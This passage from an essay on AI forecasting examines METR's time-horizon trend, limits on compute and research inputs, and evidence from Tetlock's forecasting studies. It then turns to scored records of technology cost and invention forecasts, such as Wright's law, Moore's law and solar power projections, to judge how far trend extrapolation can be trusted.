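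The growth rate is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic assumptions about human times, such as counting the people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

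Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. The table extends the 27 hours at that rate and at two slower ones. One of these, doubling every seven months, is roughly the average rate from 2019 to 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 216 hours | 1,728 hours |
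| 7 months | 3.3 times | 89 hours | 291 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 2,700 hours is well over a year. Small differences in the doubling time matter much more after two years than after one. If growth returned to the older rate, AI in late 2028 would manage tasks of about seven weeks. So far growth has sped up. Cotra calculated in her March post that the rate from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and the best models passed that by November.

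### What a horizon of 2,700 hours would show

A horizon of 2,700 hours would mean an AI could complete about half of the clearly defined software projects that take a skilled person more than a year. It could probably do much of the engineering behind AI research, which might speed up AI progress further. But METR would struggle to confirm the figure, because it would have to pay several people to spend over a year on each task.

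A long time horizon on METR's tasks would not show that AI could do most people's work. METR says its tasks resemble jobs for a new hire or freelancer with no background knowledge, while experienced employees rely on years of context. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, and at tenfold growth a year, a field with horizons 100 times shorter would be only two years behind.

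This reassurance holds only if horizons in the other fields keep growing as fast. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Judgement is harder to train this way. In November METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's test designs "borderline above the bar", an improvement on a year earlier, when every model had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to support a separate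 trend line.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam compared the extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Requiring 80% success, he found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, but Naam derived them by converting scores on another index, so they are not METR's own measurements. The 80% standard is also harsh if staff hand over some impossible tasks. If 15% are impossible, a model needs to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

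A constant gap of 33 times would amount to about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap grew between June and October, because horizons on real work rose much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, forecasts based on the trend in METR's tasks could fail even if the trend itself holds. Four months of data from two companies is not enough to tell whether the gap will keep growing.

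Time horizons are also an awkward scale for ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons thus reflected fairly small gains in ability. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose much more regularly with task length, but there are no data yet on whether this continues up to 270 or 2,700 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. On his view, we can say that one model is better than another, but not whether AI as a whole is improving exponentially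 or slowing down.

### Limits on inputs

AI progress depends on computing power, researchers and money, none of which can grow quickly forever. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing and triples its spending annually will spend $27 billion a year after three years and $59 trillion after ten, about half of the world's current annual output. Some of the recent speed-up may also come from companies moving a larger share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep rising indefinitely.

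These limits matter much more for a forecast of AGI by 2036 than for one by 2029. Alexander reports that forecasters who study AI progress closely expect companies to keep scaling at the present rate for another few years. If they are right, the forecasts of Hassabis and Legg fall within that period. If AGI does not arrive during it, progress could then slow sharply, and a forecast that simply extended the trend would be too optimistic about the 2030s.

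AI may be able to replace one of the scarce inputs, human researchers. In a November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much help this requires. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms must improve two to three times faster than before to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If output is proportional to the square root of their product, doubling output with the same computing power takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, so the help has to keep growing to maintain the faster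 pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for today is ten times the work, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report.

If that help keeps growing fast enough, the trend will steepen instead of flattening. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has so far found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. This is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Cotra's calculation also shows how a slowdown could happen. Extra work from AI adds less and less if the computing power for experiments does not grow with it, and computing power still depends on how many chips and power stations people can build.

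## The case for trusting forecasters with a scored record

Few readers can judge whether a shortage of chips will slow AI progress, and outsiders cannot see most of what METR saw at Anthropic. Readers can more easily check how a forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. On the third position, that record should count for more than the forecaster's argument or the eminence of the critics who reject it, because clever people can build persuasive arguments for opposite conclusions. Similarly, someone choosing between two racing tipsters would learn more from their results over several hundred races than from their theories about horses. The case rests mainly on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, who since the 1980s has been asking people for probabilities and checking them against what happens.

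### Tetlock's study of political experts

For his first large study, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over almost twenty years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Collins describes the basic method in course notes also titled *Expert Political judgment*. Participants rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. Ratings of 6, 3 and 1 were in effect probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

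About 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened. Specialists struggled to beat both experts from other fields and simple rules, such as assuming that leaders will lose office as often as they have in the past.

Journalists often reported something harsher. Keohane (2011) wrote in the *Boston Globe* article *That guy who called the big one?* that the experts had done about as well as chance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) disputed this reading in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, writing that the study never showed that experts were no better than chimps throwing darts. The study did show that accuracy fell as forecasts reached further into the future.

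Some experts were consistently better than others, mostly because of how they thought. Tetlock called those who know one big thing and apply it everywhere "hedgehogs", and those who know many small things "foxes", names he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In a passage quoted in Smithsonian's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong*, he described the high scorers, the foxes, as sceptical of grand schemes and "rather diffident about their own forecasting prowess".

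Forecasters who rely on a single theory, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, become too confident because every new case looks like another example of it. Someone convinced that nationalism always breaks up countries with many ethnic groups would have been right about the Soviet Union, but might also have given Canada, Nigeria and India little chance of survival. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialties, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their theory. In AI, one such theory is that more computing power will solve every problem, and another is that people always exaggerate what AI can do. Tetlock's result is a reason to give less weight to forecasters who explain everything by either theory, though it does not show that either is false.

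### The IARPA tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments with questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Five university-led teams competed for the lowest average Brier score. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which won easily. After the second year IARPA stopped funding the other university teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

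The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training in probability or none, and to work alone or with others. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that both training and teamwork improved accuracy. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across all four years.

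After the first year, Mellers and Tetlock's group put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people whom it called superforecasters, in five teams of twelve. In the second year these teams beat every other group by a wide margin. If their members had merely been lucky in the first year, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. The table gives average scores for the second year on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

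| Group | Forecasts from the first week | Forecasts from the middle two weeks | Forecasts from the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice the simple Brier score, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.50. Untrained individuals did only a little better than that in the first week of a question. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last.

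Part of the superforecasters' margin probably came from working with other excellent forecasters. No control group of equally talented people worked alone, so the table doesn't show how much of the margin came from individual skill and how much from good colleagues. Still, luck alone could not have kept the same 60 people so far ahead.

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reviewed all four years of the tournament, which produced over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. Better forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and were more willing to look for evidence against their own beliefs. The strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. Rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 10% made the forecasts significantly less accurate, so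 at least some of their fine distinctions, such as between 60% and 64%, reflected real information.

### Forecasts beyond five years

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and Tetlock's earlier study mostly looked one to five years ahead. Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce, partly because many old ones are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes.

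Tetlock had also asked a few long-range questions. In 1988 he asked 13 people, and in 1997 he asked 34, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular national borders would change. By 2022 the last of these periods had ended, and Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers. The table uses the simple Brier score, on which someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

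| Topic | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders | Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders | Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule gives every country the frequency with which such changes actually occurred. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so forecasters did well to beat the rule at 25 years. Specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over non-specialists. Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that building a bomb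 follows better-understood principles than the break-up of a state does.

This is the best evidence that people can forecast decades ahead, but there is little of it. Only three countries on the nuclear list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status, so the specialists' lead depends heavily on those three. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Nuclear status changed in about 12% of cases over 25 years, whereas METR's time horizons are growing about tenfold a year. Most of the good scores came from ruling out unlikely changes, a skill that may be much less useful for AI.

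### Why a famous success can be a bad sign

A full record also protects against trusting someone because of one spectacular success. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly forecasting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgement. They used forecasts of inflation, interest rates and other quantities that about 50 economists gave in a *Wall Street Journal* survey from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast.

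The economist who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes (six) had the worst overall record. Denrell said in a 2013 interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, that this economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first in the survey after correctly predicting high inflation for 2005. He had visited a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans, and concluded that people must have money to spend. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

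Extreme outcomes are rare, so a person who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. People who overreact to a single sign predict them often and are sometimes right. Suppose that 90 out of 100 economists are cautious and predict only 5% of crashes, while the other ten are reckless and predict a crash half the time, whatever the evidence. When a crash comes, about five reckless economists and four or five cautious ones will have predicted it. About half of the economists who become famous for predicting the crash will therefore be reckless, although only a tenth of all economists are.

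Denrell's further claim that successful bold predictions are no evidence of competence is too strong. If the 90 cautious economists could foresee 80% of crashes, 72 of them would have predicted this one, and a correct prediction would be a good sign. Denrell and Fang's result therefore depends on how foreseeable extreme outcomes are. Their data also come from three years without a financial crisis, when economists who often predicted one were bound to do badly.

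Keohane's article describes the economist Nouriel Roubini, who warned in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession. After he was proved right, he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year at almost $80. He also predicted that the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115. His 2006 warning is still impressive, but these errors show why people should be slow to trust his next one.

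If minimal AGI arrives before 2028, Legg will become famous for naming the date decades earlier. That alone would be a poor reason to believe his next prediction. His other forecasts, including any that failed, would be a better guide. Denrell and Fang's result is less useful for judging whether his current forecast is right, because they studied forecasters whose extreme predictions had already come true.

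### Why a group's forecast can be too cautious

Bold individual forecasters have poor records, and a group's average forecast is usually better than those of most of its members. But the average also tends to be too close to 50%, because each person has only part of the evidence.

Suppose two people start with even odds on whether a minister will resign. One talks to the minister's staff, the other studies the votes in parliament, and each concludes that the chance is 70%. A 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, so each person's evidence multiplied the starting odds by 7/3. Someone who had both pieces of evidence, and knew they were independent, would multiply by 7/3 twice and get odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, which is higher than the 70% average of the two forecasts.

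Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, make this correction with the formula

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*),

where *p* is the group's forecast and *a* sets how far to push it. With *p* = 0.70 and *a* = 2, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, the same as in the example. When *a* is 1 the forecast stays as it is, which is right if everyone has the same evidence. When *a* is below 1 the forecast moves towards 50%, which helps if the group was overconfident.

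Their other reason concerns careless errors near the ends of the scale. If the best estimate is 95%, someone can overshoot it by at most five points but undershoot it by far more, so errors lower the average. The median, or middle forecast, avoids this problem but still needs some correction for scattered evidence.

On 80 two-outcome questions from the first year of the tournament, the best value of *a* for the average forecast was 3.08 among people who rated themselves less expert and 2.43 among those who rated themselves more expert. That fits the theory, because people who know more of the evidence have less to gain from pooling it. The correction improved the Brier score by about 29% for the first group and 21% for the second. Baron and his co-authors fitted *a* to the same questions they scored, so the gains on new questions would probably be smaller. They have also found cases where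 the best value was below 1.

An extreme probability can therefore be the best summary of many moderate opinions. However, the formula assumes that people start from 50%, which matters a lot for unusual events. The panel of 43 superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043. With *a* = 2, the formula turns 12% into about 2%. But suppose two forecasters had each started at 2%, because new technologies rarely have such dramatic effects, and separate evidence had raised each of them to 12%. Their combined evidence would then justify about 48%. The correction should move a forecast away from its starting point, and nobody knows the right starting point for AGI. People who forecast AI also read many of the same papers and news stories, so a correction as large as either of these is hard to justify.

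### From politics to AI

The main objection to relying on scored records is that skill on short-term political questions may not carry over to forecasting rapid technical change. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers usually learned within months whether they had been right, and could adjust their methods. Someone forecasting AGI gets no such feedback. One version of the project's training also taught forecasters not to overpredict change. That is sound advice about politics, where governments and borders usually stay as they are, but it could mislead someone forecasting a quantity that has doubled every few months.

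Specialist knowledge may also matter more for AI than it did in the tournament. In Tetlock's long-range study, specialists beat educated generalists on nuclear weapons, where engineering limits what can happen. If AI is similar, the best forecasters may be AI researchers with good scored records, but there are very few such researchers because hardly any forecasts of AGI have resolved.

Forecasters can also earn good records in calm periods by dismissing dangers that have not yet materialised. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the other participants put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and his co-authors calculated that if one had broken out in those ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on their 10-year and 25-year forecasts against 0.73 for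 the others. They recommend the logarithmic score for such questions.

These objections are reasons to trust superforecasters less about AI, but they do not make anyone else's forecasts more reliable. An executive with no scored record gets the same slow feedback and also has a stake in the answer. Some of the superforecasters' habits, especially updating often, might help more in a fast-moving field. Testing whether their skill carries over requires comparing their scores on AI questions with those of AI researchers and of people who simply extended the trends.

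## How often trend forecasts of technology have come true

Forecasting by extending trends has a long record outside AI, and researchers have scored much of it, usually by hindcasting. They pick a past year, make a forecast using only data available then, and compare the forecast with what happened next. With decades of prices for dozens of products, this yields thousands of scored forecasts, far more than exist for AI.

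### Two laws of falling cost

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules for forecasting cost on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of records for each. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of building aircraft, made the most accurate forecasts. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20% and a product costs $100 after the first thousand units, it will cost $80 after two thousand and $64 after four thousand. Moore's law came a close second, in a general form which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

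The two laws give similar forecasts because the total output of nearly all 62 products grew roughly exponentially. If total output doubles every three years, a fixed fall in price per doubling is also a fixed fall every three years. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. When both laws forecast the same price, their agreement therefore adds little evidence.

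A more complex rule combining the two laws fitted past prices well but predicted later ones so badly that Nagy's group dropped it from the final comparison. Its extra flexibility let it fit random variation in the data. The same can happen with models that forecast AI progress using many adjustable parameters.

Forecasts from the simple laws were useful but rough. Using solar prices up to 2009, Nagy and his co-authors forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

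### How fast the errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated how far off a trend forecast is likely to be. From 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each using only the six most recent annual prices at that point.

Their model is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost:

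*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift, which is negative if the product is getting cheaper), and *n*ₜ is a random shock. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost, so a shock has a permanent effect. If a shortage raises the price by 10% this year, the model's forecasts for later years also rise by 10%. A forecaster who draws a fixed trend line would instead expect the price to return to the line.

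To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add *τ* times the average yearly change over the last *m* years. This forecast can go wrong in two ways. The future shocks add up, and if each has variance *K*², together they have variance *K*²*τ*. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance *K*²/*m*, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the *τ* years, which adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The variance of the error is therefore

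*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

With seven years of data, the expression in brackets is 2 + 4/7, or 2.57, for a two-year forecast and 5 + 25/7, or 8.57, for a five-year one, which is 3.3 times as large. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 1.8 times as large at five years as at two. If the forecaster knew the true drift, the error would be 1.6 times as large.

Actual squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, because unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their model matched the growth of the errors over the whole 20 years. Their forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than the trend implied.

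Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years of data that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. In their sample, the long-run average was a better guide than the recent pace, which matters for AI because METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024. But sometimes a change of pace lasts. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching cargo into space follows Wright's law closely, and that it has fallen faster with each doubling since about 2010.

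Fast trends were also noisier than slow ones. Only five of the 53 technologies became cheaper by more than about 11% a year: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. Across the sample, the yearly shocks were roughly three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement. With seven years of data and the doubled squared errors that Farmer and Lafond observed, a two-year forecast would typically miss by about 1.7 years' worth of progress, and a five-year forecast by about three. A forecast date two or three years away could therefore be wrong by a year or more even if the trend continued.

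METR's time horizons may be steadier than that, but they are growing much faster than anything in the sample. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, whereas time horizons have recently been growing about tenfold a year. The comparison is loose because a time horizon isn't a cost. Still, nobody has tested trend forecasts on a large set of technologies improving as fast as AI.

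### Experts against trend lines

Experts may know things that past prices don't show, such as plans for a new factory or subsidy. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether this knowledge improves forecasts. They took experts' past forecasts for six energy technologies, made their own with Moore's and Wright's laws, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The models' middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Actual costs also fell within the models' ranges far more often than within the experts', so the experts had been too confident.

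Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost every case. Laura Diaz Anadon, a co-author, warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered only one period and a group of related technologies. A single wave of government support could have caused most of the errors, so the results are closer to one independent test than to six.

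Experts made the opposite mistake about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Nuclear costs were rising while solar costs were falling, and in both cases extending the trend would probably have been more accurate than the experts' judgement.

Experts do better when they judge the technology and analysts estimate its cost from past data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Analysts then look up how quickly costs fell for similar designs, so the experts in effect choose the reference class. For wind power and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs.

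### Scores for published forecasts

Most published forecasts name an invention and a date instead of a price. In the 1970s George Wise sorted old predictions by field and counted how many were right (described in O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*). Albright asked a panel to score 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by 2000 (*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, 2002). Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues scored forecasts from many sources (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013), and Kott and Perconti scored predictions about weapons and military equipment (*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018). Fye's results in the table come from Kott and Perconti's review.

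| Scoring | Forecasts | Horizon | Share right | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 18 fields of technology | Various | 45% in the median field, from 18% (housing) to 78% (new materials) | Not reported |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | 33 years | Under 50% overall, about 80% for computers and communication | Mostly too early |
| Fye and colleagues | Several hundred or more | Up to 10 years | 38–39% | Early as often as late |
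| Fye and colleagues | As above | 11 years or more | 14% | Early as often as late |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s | 20 to 30 years | 76% overall, 87% for information technology, 65% for physical systems | Missed inventions not counted |

The gap between 14% and 76% comes largely from the scoring rules. Fye and her colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. By that rule, Legg's 2011 median date of 2028 would be correct if human-level machine intelligence arrived between late 2022 and early 2033. A three-year forecast would have to be within about 11 months.

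Kott and Perconti asked only whether each predicted technology existed by 2020. A robot that appeared in 2005 counted, and so did one that a single country had tested but no army used. They removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the predictions and gave partial credit. Their judges, ten senior scientists employed by the US Army, had to guess what some of the vaguer predictions meant. One source was an adventure novel. The 76% score is good evidence that people can predict decades ahead what engineers will be able to build, but weak evidence that they can predict when.

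Fye's group found the same split, with experts best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods best at predicting when. Applied to AI, this suggests giving more weight to researchers' agreement that AGI is possible than to the dates they attach to it. The 38–39% figure is a rough starting point for judging forecasts that give a date up to ten years away. It is probably too high for extreme forecasts, because Fye's group did not select forecasts that most experts rejected.

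The research behind these figures began as a project for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how it grew from 310 checked forecasts to 1,055. In the larger set, six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed. The method and how far ahead a forecast looked made a difference on average, but much of the remaining variation looked random.

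Forecasts about computers did well in three of the four scorings, probably because computers' steady improvement was already visible. Kott and Perconti report that Albright gave this explanation for the successes among the 1967 forecasts. The record is much worse where no measured trend exists. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the "breakthrough" technologies picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* were poor predictions, and that the magazine had probably paid too much attention to new science and too little to steadily improving components.

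Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that we can learn much from such scorings. A vague 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that beat people at chess but could do little else would count. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. In a small study that Kott and Perconti describe, 13 of 18 predictions about mental health care came true over 30 years, but half of the 18 were predictions that something would not happen.

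Muehlhauser finds even Fye's comparison with random guessing unconvincing. He commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, and Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report* extracted 769 of them from 17 documents. Muehlhauser also found those results hard to learn from. Scores that futurists give themselves deserve even less trust. On the blog Andy Hinesight, a futurist puts his own group's accuracy at 67% and reports that Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%.

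### Moore's law and the announcements of its end

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years from there gives about 109 billion by 2022. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced that year, has 80 billion, which is close for an extrapolation over 51 years.

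But much of that growth came from making chips bigger. The H100 has nearly 70 times the area of the 1971 chip, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years. Whether Moore's law held therefore depends on whether it is taken to mean transistors per chip or per square millimetre.

People in the industry have repeatedly said that Moore's law was ending. Moore said in 2005 that it could not continue forever. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that doubling was taking closer to two and a half years. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared the law dead, and the same month Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, called it alive and well. Huang was talking mainly about cost, since chips were no longer getting cheaper as they used to, while Gelsinger meant how many transistors Intel could pack together.

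Some of the warnings were right about part of the trend. Processor clock speeds rose for decades but largely stopped rising around 2005, and engineers kept increasing total performance by putting several processors on each chip. *The real cost of sequencing* explains the long trend as a series of S-curves, in which a new technique takes over as the previous one flattens. Someone who studies a single technique can therefore predict its limit correctly and still be wrong about the long trend.

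Chip companies also helped the forecast come true by using Moore's law to plan their research. A company that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years had to do the same. AI companies may now be sustaining their own trend in a similar way, but they can do so only while investors keep paying for it.

### Solar power and its official forecasts

Solar power is the best-known case of official forecasters refusing to extend a trend. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the *World Energy Outlook*, the series of forecasts that Alexander cited. In 2009 it projected that the world's solar capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts that year to 244 gigawatts by 2030, or about 12% a year. Capacity passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, after growing by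 at least 40% a year.

Models of the energy economy also systematically overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how much people would build, according to Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a summary of a paper by Way and colleagues (2022). *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

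Yet extending the trend could also mislead. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar power kept growing at its historical rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of all energy. The extrapolation looks far too high, though the IEA's figure also looks far too low.

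Farmer and Lafond warned that production departs from an exponential trend more readily than cost does. Panels can keep getting cheaper while builders wait for grid connections, permits and storage. Their cost forecast was also more cautious than their production forecast. It implies a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, a two-in-three chance that the price will be between 5 and 42 cents, and about a 5% chance that panels will cost more than they did in 2013.

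### The trends that nobody recorded

All these tests favour trends that lasted. Nagy's group included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of data. A product that improved rapidly for five years and then disappeared would have been left out, even though a forecast that extended its trend in the fourth year would have been badly wrong.

Farmer and Lafond's sample has a similar problem. They took whatever price records they could find, then dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, crude oil and petrol. They judged improvement from each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. They reran the test on random halves of the remaining 53 technologies and got much the same result, but this cannot correct for technologies missing from the 53.

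The sample also depends on when the records stop. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and most of the chemical prices come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The next year, an oil crisis sharply raised the cost of the raw materials for many of those chemicals. If the records had continued, forecasts based on some of the steadiest trends in the sample would probably have had large errors.

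For AI, the most useful figure would be the share of technologies that improved rapidly for seven years and then kept the same pace for another three. Neither sample provides it, because both leave out trends that ended early. The true share is probably lower than these studies suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

A forecast of AGI also needs an agreed threshold for AGI, whereas a cost forecast can use a known price. Farmer and Lafond show how to estimate when solar panels will become cheaper than a rival whose price is known. If the rival starts at a third of the price of solar and its price stays constant, solar has an even chance of undercutting it after about 11 years. If experts disagree by a factor of 100 about the time horizon required for AGI, their dates differ by two years at the recent pace of growth, but by nearly four if growth returns to its older rate.

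An error in a technology's predicted price or performance can also mean a large error in the date it reaches a given level. In Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast for 2030, the typical error is a factor of about 2.8 in price, which is about ten years of progress if prices fall 10% a year. A forecaster could therefore be right about the direction and roughly right about the speed, and still be wrong by a decade about when solar reaches a particular price. On a trend as fast as METR's, an error of the same size would shift the date by only months.

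## The 1960 forecast of infinite population by November 2026

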